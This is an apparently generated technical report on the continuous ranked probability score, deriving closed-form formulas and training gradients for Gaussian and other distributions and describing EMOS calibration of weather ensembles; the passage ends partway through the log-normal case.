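# The closed-form continuous ranked probability score for location-scale distributions, and training forecasters without sampling

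## What is the continuous ranked probability score, and why does it reward an honest forecast?

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how well a probability forecast of a numerical quantity, such as tomorrow's noon temperature, matches the value that occurs. It compares the forecast, which is a probability distribution, with the single observed value and gives a penalty, so lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel write in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) that it is the most popular score for real-valued variables in meteorology. Forecasters of electricity load and prices also use it widely.

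Models can also be trained to minimise the CRPS. Statisticians have fitted weather-forecasting models this way since at least 2005, and *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) discusses models trained this way to imitate physical systems. For many familiar distributions the score has an exact formula, so neither grading nor training requires random draws from the forecast.

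### Distributions, models and losses

Y is the temperature before it is measured, and y is the measured value. A forecast of Y is a probability distribution, commonly described by its cumulative distribution function F or its density f. F(x) is the probability that Y is at most x, and it rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. The density f is the slope of F. Multiplying f by the length of a short interval gives roughly the probability that Y falls in that interval, but f itself can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. The expectation E of a random quantity is its average over the distribution, with each possible value weighted by its probability. If X is a random draw from the forecast, E|X − 23| is the average distance between such draws and 23.

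A Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, is defined by its centre μ and width σ. A forecast with μ = 20 °C and σ = 2 °C puts about 68% of its probability between 18 and 22 °C. Every Gaussian is a shifted and stretched copy of the standard one, which has centre 0 and width 1. Other distributions can be shifted and stretched in the same way. If X₀ is a draw from a fixed standard distribution, the distributions of μ + σX₀ for all μ and all positive σ form a location-scale family, with location μ and scale σ. If the standard distribution has cumulative distribution function F₀, the member with location μ and scale σ has F(x) = F₀((x − μ)/σ). The logistic and Laplace distributions form such families, as does Student's t if its tail parameter is fixed. The standardised error z = (y − μ)/σ measures how far the observation y is from the forecast's location, in units of its scale. For the forecast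 above, a reading of 23 °C gives z = 1.5.

A forecasting model in this setting takes some inputs, say today's pressure and the output of a weather simulation, and returns a μ and a σ. Its behaviour depends on adjustable parameters θ, perhaps two or three in a regression and millions in a neural network. To fit them one needs a training loss: a function that assigns a penalty to each pair of forecast and observation. With the CRPS in that role, and n past cases, the quantity to minimise is

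L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ CRPS(Fᵢ, yᵢ),

where Fᵢ is the distribution that the model issues for case i. The gradient of L is the list of its slopes with respect to every parameter. The training program computes it, moves the parameters a small step in the downhill direction, and repeats. By the chain rule, the score itself has to contribute only two slopes per case, one with respect to μ and one with respect to σ, and the rest of the computation belongs to the model.

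### The definition, with one temperature forecast

The score is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

with the integral running over the whole real line. The symbol 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 when y is at most x and 0 otherwise. As a function of x it is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed value, which is exactly the cumulative distribution function of a forecaster who knew y in advance. The CRPS is therefore the total squared gap between the curve someone issued and the curve that perfect foresight would have produced.

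Suppose the forecast is the Gaussian with μ = 20 °C and σ = 2 °C, and the thermometer shows 23 °C. Below 23 °C the step is 0, so the gap is F itself. At 18 °C, F is 0.16, so the squared gap is about 0.03. The squared gap rises to 0.25 at 20 °C, 0.71 at 22 °C, and 0.87 just below 23 °C. At 23 °C the step jumps to 1, so the gap drops to 0.07 and its square to less than 0.005. The area under the squared gap is 1.99 °C, almost all of it to the left of the observation.

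The CRPS is the Brier score integrated over all thresholds. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, grades a yes-or-no prediction by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. At the 22 °C threshold, the forecast gives a probability of 0.84 that the temperature will be at most 22 °C. The actual temperature was higher, so the outcome is 0 and the Brier score is 0.84² ≈ 0.71, which is the value of the integrand at 22 °C.

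Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, arrived at the score while looking for a payment scheme that would lead a person to reveal a whole distribution truthfully. They imagined an experimenter who picks a threshold u and uses a scoring rule for yes-or-no events to pay the subject for the probability they gave to the outcome being at or below u. A subject who does not know u can do no better than to be truthful everywhere. Because this payment depends heavily on the arbitrary choice of u, they replaced it with its integral over all u. They also allowed the experimenter to give some thresholds more weight than others; equal weights and the quadratic rule yield the CRPS. A footnote credits Brown with an apparently equivalent rule, derived differently. The journal version, which most of the literature cites as the origin, is Matheson and Winkler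 (1976), *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*.

They objected that the older rules for continuous forecasts depended on the density at the observed value and ignored how much probability lay nearby. For example, one forecast might spread its probability evenly between 20 and 22 °C, and another evenly between 10 and 12 °C. If the observed temperature is 23 °C, both forecasts give it zero density, so a rule that depends only on that density cannot distinguish them. The CRPS can, because it is 1.67 for the first forecast and 11.67 for the second.

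The squared gap has no units and dx is in degrees, so the score is in degrees. Changing the unit of measurement multiplies every score by the same factor, so comparisons between scores don't change. Waghmare and Ziegel give the example of wind speed, where fitting a model in knots or in kilometres per hour gives the same distribution, expressed in the chosen unit.

For a forecast that names a single value m with certainty, F is a step at m. The gap is then 1 between m and y and 0 elsewhere, so the CRPS is the absolute error |y − m|. A forecast of exactly 20 °C scores 3 when 23 °C occurs, against 1.99 for the Gaussian. The CRPS therefore puts deterministic and probabilistic forecasts on one scale, which is part of why Gneiting and Raftery (2005) value it in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. The 2007 article version of that report became the standard reference on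 the subject.

### A second form: distance minus spread

The integral has an equivalent expression that involves only average distances. Let X and X′ be two independent draws from the forecast. Then

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

The derivation rests on one observation about distance. For two numbers a and b, the steps 1{a ≤ x} and 1{b ≤ x} differ exactly when x lies between a and b, so |a − b| is the length of the stretch on which one step has jumped and the other has not. Write H for 1{y ≤ x}. At a given x, the draw X has passed the threshold with probability F, which means that X and y disagree there with probability F(1 − H) + H(1 − F). Two draws X and X′ disagree with probability 2F(1 − F). Integrating over x gives

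E|X − y| = ∫ (F + H − 2FH) dx and ½E|X − X′| = ∫ (F − F²) dx.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves ∫ (F² − 2FH + H) dx. Since H is always 0 or 1, H² = H, and the integrand is (F − H)². In the temperature example, the two parts are 3.12 and 1.13, and their difference is 1.99, as found before.

The first part pulls the forecast towards the observation. On its own, it would be minimised over a long record of readings by putting all the probability on the median, since any spread around that point only adds distance. The second part, the spread term, prevents this by lowering the score as the forecast widens. Its weight must be exactly one half. Suppose the truth is Gaussian and the forecaster may choose any Gaussian. If the weight on E|X − X′| is 0.6, the forecast with the lowest expected score is 60% too wide, and if it is 0.4, that forecast is 31% too narrow. From about 0.71 upwards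 there is no best width, because widening the forecast always improves the expected score.

Gneiting and Raftery used the second form to write the score of a Gaussian forecast in closed form, that is, as an exact expression in standard functions. They report that a lack of exact expressions had hampered use of the CRPS and that earlier authors had proposed numerical integration. The CRPS can also be written in terms of quantiles, as twice the integral of the pinball loss over all probability levels α from 0 to 1. The pinball loss is α for each degree the observation lies above the forecast's α-quantile, and 1 − α for each degree it lies below.

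### Why honesty gives the best expected score

A scoring rule is any function S(F, y) that grades a forecast distribution F against an outcome y. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, liken such rules to error measures, with a distribution in the place that a point prediction has in squared error. A rule is proper if, whatever the true distribution G may be, reporting G gives an expected score at least as low as reporting anything else:

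E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y) for every F, when Y follows G.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if, when outcomes follow a distribution G, reporting G gives a lower expected penalty than reporting any other distribution F. A forecaster who believes G and wants to minimize their expected penalty will therefore report G.

Many sensible-looking rules fail this test. One such rule rewards a forecaster with the density she gave to the value that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery show that if she believes in a standard Gaussian, she expects a reward of 0.28 for reporting it but almost 0.40 for reporting a very narrow block of probability around zero, so the rule encourages her to exaggerate her certainty. They find the same fault in the predictive model choice criterion, an established measure that adds the forecast's variance to the squared error of its mean. Under that criterion, the best strategy is to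 claim complete certainty, whatever the forecaster believes.

For the CRPS the proof of strict propriety takes a few lines, and Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, give it in essentially this form. Let Y follow G. At a fixed threshold x, the indicator 1{Y ≤ x} has expectation G(x), and it equals its own square, so

E(F(x) − 1{Y ≤ x})² = F(x)² − 2F(x)G(x) + G(x) = (F(x) − G(x))² + G(x)(1 − G(x)).

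Integrating over all x gives

E CRPS(F, Y) = ∫ (F − G)² dx + ∫ G(1 − G) dx.

The last integral measures the spread of the true distribution, so the forecaster can't change it. It is the part of the penalty that comes from the weather being uncertain. The other integral is the added penalty for a wrong forecast. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two curves coincide. Matheson and Winkler had already split the expected score this way, and described one part as rewarding honesty and the other as rewarding expertise, or sharpness.

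The guarantee holds only on average, so another forecast can score better than the honest one on a single day. Every forecast in the table is centred at 20 °C, and the last column gives the expected score when the true distribution is Gaussian with μ = 20 and σ = 2.

| Forecast | Score if 20 °C occurs | Score if 23 °C occurs | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C with certainty | 0 | 3.00 | 1.60 |
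| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.23 | 2.44 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian, σ = 2 (the truth) | 0.47 | 1.99 | 1.13 |
| Gaussian, σ = 4 | 0.93 | 1.79 | 1.31 |

The overconfident forecasts score best on a day that reaches exactly 20 °C, and the overcautious one scores best at 23 °C. The honest forecast is best on neither day, but it has the lowest expected score. The margins are small. Halving the true width adds 0.09 °C to the expected score and doubling it adds 0.18 °C, on top of the 1.13 °C that no forecaster can avoid. Using the right width but placing the centre one degree off adds 0.14 °C.

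Gneiting and Raftery state that the CRPS is proper for all distributions on the real line and strictly proper for those with a finite mean, in the sense that E|X| is finite. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean, shows why strict propriety needs this condition. A Cauchy forecast still has a finite CRPS against any one observation, since the squared gap shrinks quickly enough in the tails, but both terms of the second form are infinite, so their difference is undefined. If the truth is Cauchy, the integral of G(1 − G) is infinite, so every forecast, honest or not, has the same infinite expected score.

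### What propriety means for a trained model

In training, the true distribution changes with the model's inputs, but the same argument applies at each value of the inputs. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general result that issuing the correct distribution for every input uniquely minimises the expected loss exactly when the scoring rule is strictly proper. They compare this with squared error, which leads a regression to the conditional mean. Minimising the average CRPS fits σ along with μ, even though the data contain only one temperature per day and never a "correct σ".

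This result assumes that the model can represent the true distribution. If the true distribution is skewed and the model can only output Gaussians, propriety does not determine which Gaussian it should choose. Different strictly proper scores, such as the CRPS and the negative log-likelihood, can favor different Gaussians, so choosing a score means judging which errors matter. The scores can also disagree about which of two flawed forecasters is better, as *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) also points out, and according to Waghmare and Ziegel, even an infinite amount of data need not resolve the disagreement.

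When a model predicts many quantities at once, the usual loss averages the CRPS over all of them, for instance over every point of a weather map. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* notes that this average is proper only for the marginals, the separate distributions of the individual quantities. If two neighbouring towns are always warm or cold together, a forecast that gets each town's distribution right but treats the towns as unrelated has the same average CRPS as one that also captures the link.

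### A warning about signs

In this report, a lower score is better, as in most recent work. Some papers use the opposite convention, including the most influential one, by Gneiting and Raftery. They treat scores as rewards to maximise, put a minus sign in front of the integral, and write CRPS* for the lower-is-better version. Their Gaussian formula also has the reversed sign, so using it unchanged as a loss to minimise will train the model to move its forecasts away from the data.

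## How can the score be computed exactly for a location-scale distribution?

The score of 1.99 °C found above for the forecast with μ = 20 °C and σ = 2 °C is the area under the squared gap, which one could compute by adding up thin strips. A training program would have to repeat that sum for every past case at every step. In a location-scale family, however, every member's score is a rescaled version of the same function of the standardised error z. For many families that function has an exact formula, which the program can use instead of the sum.

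### One function for the whole family

From here on, X is a draw from the family's standard distribution, F is the cumulative distribution function of X, and f is its density, without the subscript used earlier. The score of the forecast with location μ and scale σ is

CRPS = ∫ (F((x − μ)/σ) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

Now substitute x = μ + σt, which amounts to measuring temperature from μ in units of σ. The argument of F becomes t. The step jumped at x = y, so it now jumps at t = (y − μ)/σ, which is z. A strip of width dt covers σ dt degrees. The result is the scaling identity:

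CRPS = σ ∫ (F(t) − 1{z ≤ t})² dt = σ·g(z).

Here g(z) is the score of the standard distribution when the value z occurs. Jordan and colleagues state the identity separately for each such family in their catalogue of formulas. Because of this identity, very different forecasts can share one calculation. A Gaussian temperature forecast with μ = 20 °C and σ = 2 °C has z = 1.5 if the observed temperature is 23 °C. A Gaussian pressure forecast with μ = 1000 millibars and σ = 4 millibars also has z = 1.5 if the observed pressure is 1006 millibars. In both cases g(z) is 0.994, and multiplying by σ gives scores of 1.99 °C and 3.98 millibars.

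The σ in front is easy to overlook but essential in training. Without it, a Gaussian model could lower its loss on every case by widening the forecast, because a larger σ brings z closer to 0, where g is smallest. With the factor included, widening the forecast also multiplies g(z) by a larger σ.

### What goes into the formula

The distance-minus-spread form of the score, applied to the standard distribution, gives

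g(z) = E|X − z| − ½E|X − X′|.

Only the average distance E|X − z| depends on the observation. To work it out, split the draws into those below z, whose distance is z − t, and those above it, whose distance is t − z:

If X has density f, splitting the expectation at z gives E|X − z| = ∫ (z − t) f(t) dt over t < z, plus ∫ (t − z) f(t) dt over t > z.

The lower integral contains z times the probability of falling below z, which is zF(z). It also contains the partial mean

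m(z) = ∫ t f(t) dt, taken over t up to z.

This is the part of the mean that comes from values up to z. It is not the average of those values, since nothing divides it by F(z). The lower integral is therefore zF(z) − m(z). Above z, the remaining part of the mean is E[X] − m(z) and the remaining probability is 1 − F(z), so the upper integral is E[X] − m(z) − z(1 − F(z)). Adding the two and subtracting the spread term gives

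g(z) = z(2F(z) − 1) + E[X] − 2m(z) − ½E|X − X′|.

Scoring any member of a family requires the family's cumulative distribution F, its partial mean m and one constant, the spread term. The partial mean m(z) approaches the full mean E[X] as z grows, so m also gives E[X]. The mean must be finite, which rules out the Cauchy distribution.

The spread term equals ∫ F(1 − F) dt, as shown earlier, and someone has to work it out only once per family. Another route is sometimes easier. For any two numbers, |a − b| = 2 max(a, b) − (a + b), and the larger of two independent draws has mean 2E[X F(X)], so

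½E|X − X′| = 2E[X F(X)] − E[X].

*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions* (2019) uses this step to derive a more general formula, in which some thresholds count more than others.

Splitting the distance at the observation also works outside location-scale families. *On modelling positive continuous data with spatio-temporal dependence* (2018) does this for the Weibull distribution, which describes positive quantities. Here the constant comes from the Gini ratio, which is the spread term divided by the mean.

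If F or m has no expression in standard functions, the recipe gives no closed form. The scaling identity still helps because g depends on a single number, so a program could tabulate g once and use the table for every μ and σ.

### The Gaussian, step by step

Φ and φ denote the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard Gaussian, with φ(t) = exp(−t²/2)/√(2π). Φ has no expression in elementary functions, but it counts as a standard function because numerical libraries can evaluate it.

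The partial mean is unusually simple. Differentiating φ(t) gives −tφ(t), so the integral of tφ(t) up to z is

m(z) = −φ(z).

The mean E[X] is 0 by symmetry. The average distance from a draw to z is therefore

E|X − z| = z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z).

For the constant, take the difference X − X′ of two independent draws. It is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so it behaves like √2 times a standard draw. The average absolute value of a standard draw follows from the last formula with z = 0, and is 2φ(0) = √(2/π), or about 0.80. Hence E|X − X′| = √2·√(2/π) = 2/√π, and the spread term is half of that, 1/√π, or about 0.56. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) gives essentially the same derivation in an appendix. The complete formula is

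CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π].

In the temperature example, z = (23 − 20)/2 = 1.5, Φ(1.5) = 0.9332 and φ(1.5) = 0.1295. The first term in the bracket is 1.5 × 0.8664 = 1.2996, the second is 0.2590, and the constant subtracted from them is 0.5642, so the bracket equals 0.9944. Multiplying by the scale of 2 °C gives a score of 1.99 °C, the same as the area under the squared gap.

When y is far from μ relative to σ, Φ(z) is close to 0 or 1 and φ(z) is negligible, so the score is approximately |y − μ| − 0.56σ, which is the absolute error minus an amount proportional to the stated uncertainty. As σ shrinks to zero, the score approaches the absolute error.

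When the observation falls exactly on the centre, the formula gives σ(2φ(0) − 1/√π), or about 0.234σ, which is a useful check on any printed or programmed version. *Analytical Expressions to Compute the Continuous Ranked Probability Score (CRPS)* (Villez, 2017) derives the formula in detail but gets 2/√π instead of 1/√π, because it gives the mean absolute value of a zero-mean Gaussian as 2σ√(2/π), twice the correct value. With that constant, a centred forecast would score −0.33σ, which is impossible because the score is the integral of a square and can't be negative.

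When the truth is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the spread term σ/√π is also the unavoidable part of the expected score, which was 1.13 °C in the earlier example. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) uses this term to estimate how much of a prediction's uncertainty is irreducible. When several neural networks each predict a Gaussian, one of the paper's estimates is the average of their σ values divided by √π.

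### The two slopes that training uses

For any location-scale family with a density, the slopes with respect to μ and σ follow from the derivative of g. Differentiating z(2F(z) − 1) gives 2F(z) − 1 + 2zf(z), and differentiating −2m(z) gives −2zf(z). The terms with the density cancel, which leaves

g′(z) = 2F(z) − 1.

If the observation z moves up slightly, it gets farther from every draw below it and closer to every draw above it. The average distance therefore changes at the rate F(z) − (1 − F(z)), the probability of a draw below z minus the probability of a draw above it.

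Raising μ by one degree lowers z by 1/σ. The slope with respect to μ is thus σ·g′(z)·(−1/σ), or

∂CRPS/∂μ = 1 − 2F(z).

Changing σ has two effects, since σ multiplies g and also changes z. Together they give g(z) − z·g′(z), and the terms with F cancel:

∂CRPS/∂σ = E[X] − 2m(z) − ½E|X − X′|.

For the Gaussian this is 2φ(z) − 1/√π.

In the example, the slope for μ is 1 − 2 × 0.9332 = −0.87 and the slope for σ is 0.2590 − 0.5642 = −0.31. Both are negative, so a training step raises both parameters, which makes the forecast warmer and wider. A step of one tenth of each slope raises μ to 20.09 and σ to 2.03, and lowers that day's score from 1.99 to 1.91.

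The table applies the formulas to the same forecast, μ = 20 °C and σ = 2 °C, with different observations.

| Observed | z | CRPS | Slope for μ | Slope for σ | Effect of a training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 °C | −1.5 | 1.99 | +0.87 | −0.31 | colder and wider |
| 20 °C | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | +0.23 | narrower |
| 21 °C | 0.5 | 0.66 | −0.38 | +0.14 | warmer and narrower |
| 21.67 °C | 0.83 | 0.99 | −0.59 | 0 | warmer |
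| 23 °C | 1.5 | 1.99 | −0.87 | −0.31 | warmer and wider |
| 26 °C | 3 | 4.87 | −1.00 | −0.56 | warmer and wider |

The slope for μ depends only on the observation's percentile in the forecast. It is zero at the median and never exceeds 1 in size. The slope for σ changes sign where 2φ(z) = 1/√π, that is, at z² = ln 2, or |z| ≈ 0.83. An observation within 0.83σ of μ narrows the forecast, and one farther away widens it. This slope is also bounded, between −0.56 and +0.23, whereas the slopes of the negative log-likelihood are unbounded.

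These pushes let a model learn a width from data that contain only one temperature per day. If the forecast distribution is correct, F(z) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the slope for μ averages to zero. The slope for σ also averages to zero, because the mean of 2φ(z) over Gaussian z is exactly 1/√π. In that case, about 59% of days push σ down, and the other 41% push it up harder on average. If σ is too small, large values of |z| become more common and the average push is upward.

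Camporeale and Carè (2020), in *Estimation of Accurate and Calibrated Uncertainties in Deterministic models*, study the σ slope with μ fixed. They take μ from a physics model that outputs a single number, and learn only its uncertainty. For a single fixed error ε, they find that the score is lowest at σ² = ε²/ln 2, which makes σ about 1.2 times the size of the error. After a 3 °C error, the best σ in hindsight would have been 3.6 °C. They point out that if every case reached this minimum, every |z| would be 0.83, whereas the standardised errors of a calibrated Gaussian forecast should follow a bell curve. They conclude that there is a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, and add a calibration term to the loss.

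I think that conclusion is too strong as a statement about the score.

They conflict when σ can be fitted to each individual error. A forecasting model has to choose σ from its inputs before the error occurs, and cases with similar inputs get a similar σ. When the score is averaged over those cases, the best σ is the one that matches the actual spread of their errors. The single-case minimum matters mainly for overfitting, because a model flexible enough to memorise its training errors will fit a separate σ to each of them.

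The rest of the gradient comes from the chain rule. If a model outputs the variance σ² instead of σ, the score's slope with respect to σ² is its slope with respect to σ divided by 2σ, which is −0.08 in the example. *Loss-Based Variational Bayes Prediction* (2021) derives the gradient for a GARCH model, a standard tool in finance in which today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and yesterday's squared error. The score contributes the factor 2Φ(z) − 1 as before, and only the derivatives of the model's variance equation are new.

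### Correcting weather ensembles in 2005

Jordan and colleagues credit the Gaussian formula to *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (2005). Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues needed the formula for a practical problem and derived it from the original integral by repeated integration by parts.

Weather centres run their physical models several times from slightly different starting conditions. The resulting set of forecasts, called an ensemble, indicates the uncertainty, but it usually has systematic biases and too little spread. The University of Washington ensemble consisted of five runs of one regional model, each with starting data from a different source. If the observation were equally likely to take any of the six ranks among the five forecasts, it would fall inside their range two thirds of the time. For surface temperature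 two days ahead, it fell inside the range only 29% of the time.

Gneiting and colleagues replaced the five numbers x₁, …, x₅ with a Gaussian whose parameters depend on them:

μ = a + b₁x₁ + … + b₅x₅ and σ² = c + dS²,

where S² is the variance of the five forecasts. The location is a weighted average of the members with a correction for bias. The variance can grow when the members disagree, and if their disagreement carries no information, the fit can set d close to zero. The method is called ensemble model output statistics, or EMOS.

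To fit the eight coefficients, they inserted these expressions into the Gaussian formula and averaged over the k forecasts in the training data:

(1/k) Σᵢ σᵢ[zᵢ(2Φ(zᵢ) − 1) + 2φ(zᵢ) − 1/√π].

This is an explicit function of a, b₁ to b₅, c and d. They minimised it with the Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno algorithm, a general-purpose method that uses successive gradients to estimate the function's curvature and choose better steps. To keep d non-negative, they wrote it as δ² and searched over δ. They warn that the search may miss the global optimum and that its result can depend on the starting values.

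The slope derived above for the intercept a is the average of 1 − 2Φ(zᵢ). It is zero at a minimum, so the observations fall, on average, at the 50th percentile of their forecasts. The slope for c is the average of (2φ(zᵢ) − 1/√π)/(2σᵢ). When it is zero, the terms from cases where a wider forecast would lower the score cancel the terms from cases where a narrower one would.

They refitted the model for each forecast day, using the 40 most recent days with data. A short window adapts quickly to the season, while a long one gives steadier coefficients. As the window grew from 19 to 62 days, the pressure forecasts improved sharply until about 30 days, changed little between 30 and 45, and slowly worsened after that.

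For example, in a forecast of sea-level pressure at Hope Airport in British Columbia, issued on 25 May 2000, the fitted weights were 0.38, 0.36, −0.16, 0.01 and 0.29, with c = 5.74 and d = 0.00. The ensemble's spread had been a poor guide to its errors in the preceding weeks, so the fit gave it no weight and used σ = √5.74 ≈ 2.4 millibars. The central two-thirds interval ran from 1007.3 to 1011.9 millibars, whereas the five members ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8. The observed pressure fell at the forecast's 28th percentile, giving z ≈ −0.58 and a CRPS of about 0.88 millibars. As a training case, this observation would have pushed the forecast towards lower pressure and a narrower distribution.

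The negative weight arose because three of the five members used starting data from the same US centre and were almost copies of one another, so the regression could offset a negative weight on one with a larger positive weight on another. Setting negative weights to zero and refitting gave a model that forecast equally well and was easier to interpret.

The test covered 39 days in spring 2000. The table compares the method with the raw ensemble and with an ensemble in which a separate regression had corrected each member's bias. For both ensembles, the CRPS is that of a Gaussian with the ensemble's mean and variance. Coverage is the share of observations inside the interval that should contain 66.7% of them.

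| Forecast | Temperature CRPS (K) | Temperature coverage | Pressure CRPS (millibars) | Pressure coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 2.07 | 28.7% | 1.61 | 53.9% |
| Bias-corrected ensemble | 1.89 | 31.1% | 1.66 | 40.7% |
| EMOS, fitted by minimum CRPS | 1.61 | 68.6% | 1.39 | 65.9% |

Correcting the bias alone left the intervals far too narrow, so much of the improvement in coverage must come from fitting the width. The 40-day window was chosen on the same test days, which may make the pressure results look slightly better than they should, though windows of 30 to 45 days did about equally well. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using the CRPS as the loss, because the same Gaussian model fitted with another proper score would correct bias and width too.

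ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, compared several ways of calibrating its ensemble for individual stations, and EMOS gave the best results for every weather variable it tested. Hakvoort, François and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules*, describe EMOS as one of the most common correction methods in both research and operational forecasting. Their linear version keeps the variance positive by passing it through the function ln(1 + eˣ), and they also use a neural network to supply the parameters.

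Other neural-network models also use the closed form. *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (2025) trains with it to avoid sampling, which helps most when the layer that enforces physical or other constraints on the predictions takes a lot of computation.

A Gaussian suits temperature and pressure, whose forecast errors are roughly bell-shaped. Gneiting and colleagues noted that a Gaussian is unlikely to suit precipitation or cloud cover. For wind speed, which cannot be negative and has a long upper tail, Hakvoort and colleagues use truncated Gaussian, log-normal and generalised extreme value distributions.

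## Which distributions have an exact formula, and what can go wrong when it is programmed?

Forecasters often need a distribution other than the Gaussian: one with heavier tails, one that excludes negative wind speeds, or one that puts a lump of probability on exactly zero rain. The recipe from the Gaussian case,

g(z) = z(2F(z) − 1) + E[X] − 2m(z) − ½E|X − X′|,

gives an exact formula for many of them. Jordan and colleagues list the results in an appendix, and scoringrules' *Parametric forecast distributions*, the documentation of a Python package, repeats them. A correct formula can still fail in a program through rounding or a lost gradient, and some printed versions contain errors.

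### Logistic, Laplace, uniform and Student's t

The logistic distribution resembles a Gaussian with somewhat heavier tails. Its cumulative distribution function is F(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) and its density is f = F(1 − F). The spread term equals ∫ F(1 − F) dt, which here is the integral of a density and therefore exactly 1. Integration by parts gives the partial mean m(z) = zF(z) − log(1 + exp(z)), with log the natural logarithm. Since log(1 + exp(z)) = z − log F(z), the terms in zF(z) cancel and

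g(z) = z − 2 log F(z) − 1.

The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and density ½exp(−|t|). The average distance from a draw to z is |z| + exp(−|z|), and the spread term is 3/4, so

g(z) = |z| + exp(−|z|) − 3/4.

For a uniform forecast, let μ be the centre and σ half the width. Then g(z) = z²/2 + 1/6 inside the interval and |z| − 1/3 outside it. The earlier forecast that spread its probability evenly between 20 and 22 °C has μ = 21 and σ = 1. An observation of 23 °C gives z = 2 and a score of 1.67, as before.

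Student's t has an extra parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, which controls the tails. A small ν makes extreme values common, and as ν grows the distribution approaches the Gaussian. Its density is

f(t) = (1 + t²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2) / (√ν B(½, ν/2)),

where B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b) is the beta function and Γ, the gamma function, extends the factorial to non-integers. Differentiating (ν + t²)f(t) gives −(ν − 1)t f(t), so the partial mean is −(ν + z²)f(z)/(ν − 1), and the full formula is

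g(z) = z(2F(z) − 1) + 2f(z)(ν + z²)/(ν − 1) − 2√ν B(½, ν − ½) / ((ν − 1)B(½, ν/2)²).

The case ν = 2 makes a good check, because everything in it is elementary. B(½, 1) = 2 and B(½, 3/2) = π/2, so the constant is π/(2√2). The density is (2 + t²)^(−3/2), and 2F(z) − 1 = z/√(2 + z²). The first two terms add up to (z² + 2)/√(2 + z²), which leaves

g(z) = √(2 + z²) − π/(2√2).

The general formula requires ν above 1, because the recipe needs a finite mean. At ν = 1 the distribution is the Cauchy, which has a closed form even though the recipe does not apply to it. Integrating the slope 2F(z) − 1 outwards from the centre gives its score as (2/π)[z arctan z − ½ log(1 + z²) + log 2]. Just above ν = 1 the general formula is correct but loses precision when computed. At ν = 1.001 and z = 0, it subtracts two numbers near 640 to obtain 0.44, which loses about three of the seven significant digits that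 32-bit arithmetic provides.

The table gives g only for z ≥ 0 because all the distributions in it are symmetric. The last column shows the result of each formula for μ = 20 °C, σ = 2 °C and an observation of 23 °C.

| Distribution | g(z) for z ≥ 0 | Spread term | g(0) | Score (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π | 0.564 | 0.234 | 1.99 |
| Logistic | z − 2 log F(z) − 1 | 1 | 0.386 | 1.81 |
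| Laplace | z + exp(−z) − 3/4 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 1.95 |
| Uniform, half-width σ | z²/2 + 1/6 up to z = 1, then z − 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 2.33 |
| Student's t, ν = 2 | √(2 + z²) − π/(2√2) | 1.111 | 0.303 | 1.90 |

The values in the last column can't be used to rank the families, because the same σ gives a different standard deviation in each. The standard deviation is 1.81σ for the logistic, 1.41σ for the Laplace and 0.58σ for the uniform, and it is infinite for the t distribution with ν = 2. The fitted σ is therefore likely to shrink when a logistic output replaces a Gaussian one.

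### Closed form does not imply location-scale

The gamma distribution describes positive quantities with a long upper tail. It has a shape α and a rate β. Writing F(y; α) for its cumulative distribution function at a fixed β, the score for y ≥ 0 is

CRPS = y(2F(y; α) − 1) − (α/β)(2F(y; α + 1) − 1) − 1/(β B(½, α)).

The recipe still produces this formula. The mean is α/β, the partial mean is (α/β)F(y; α + 1), and the last fraction is the spread term. If α is fixed, 1/β is an ordinary scale parameter and the score is (1/β)·g(βy). If the model also predicts α, g changes from one forecast to the next.

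The beta distribution, for quantities between 0 and 1 such as the fraction of the sky under cloud, has two shape parameters:

CRPS = y(2F(y; α, β) − 1) + (α/(α + β))(1 − 2F(y; α + 1, β)) − 2B(2α, 2β)/((α + β)B(α, β)²).

Stretching the beta distribution from [0, 1] to another interval multiplies the score by the new interval's length, but α and β still determine the shape. With α = β = 1 the distribution is uniform and the spread term is 1/6, half the value in the table, because the unit here is the interval's full width rather than half of it.

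The log-normal distribution causes more confusion. A quantity y is log-normal if log y is Gaussian with centre μ and width σ. With z = (log y − μ)/σ, the score is

CRPS = y(2Φ(z) − 1) − 2 exp(μ + σ²/2)[Φ(z − σ) + Φ(σ/√2) − 1].

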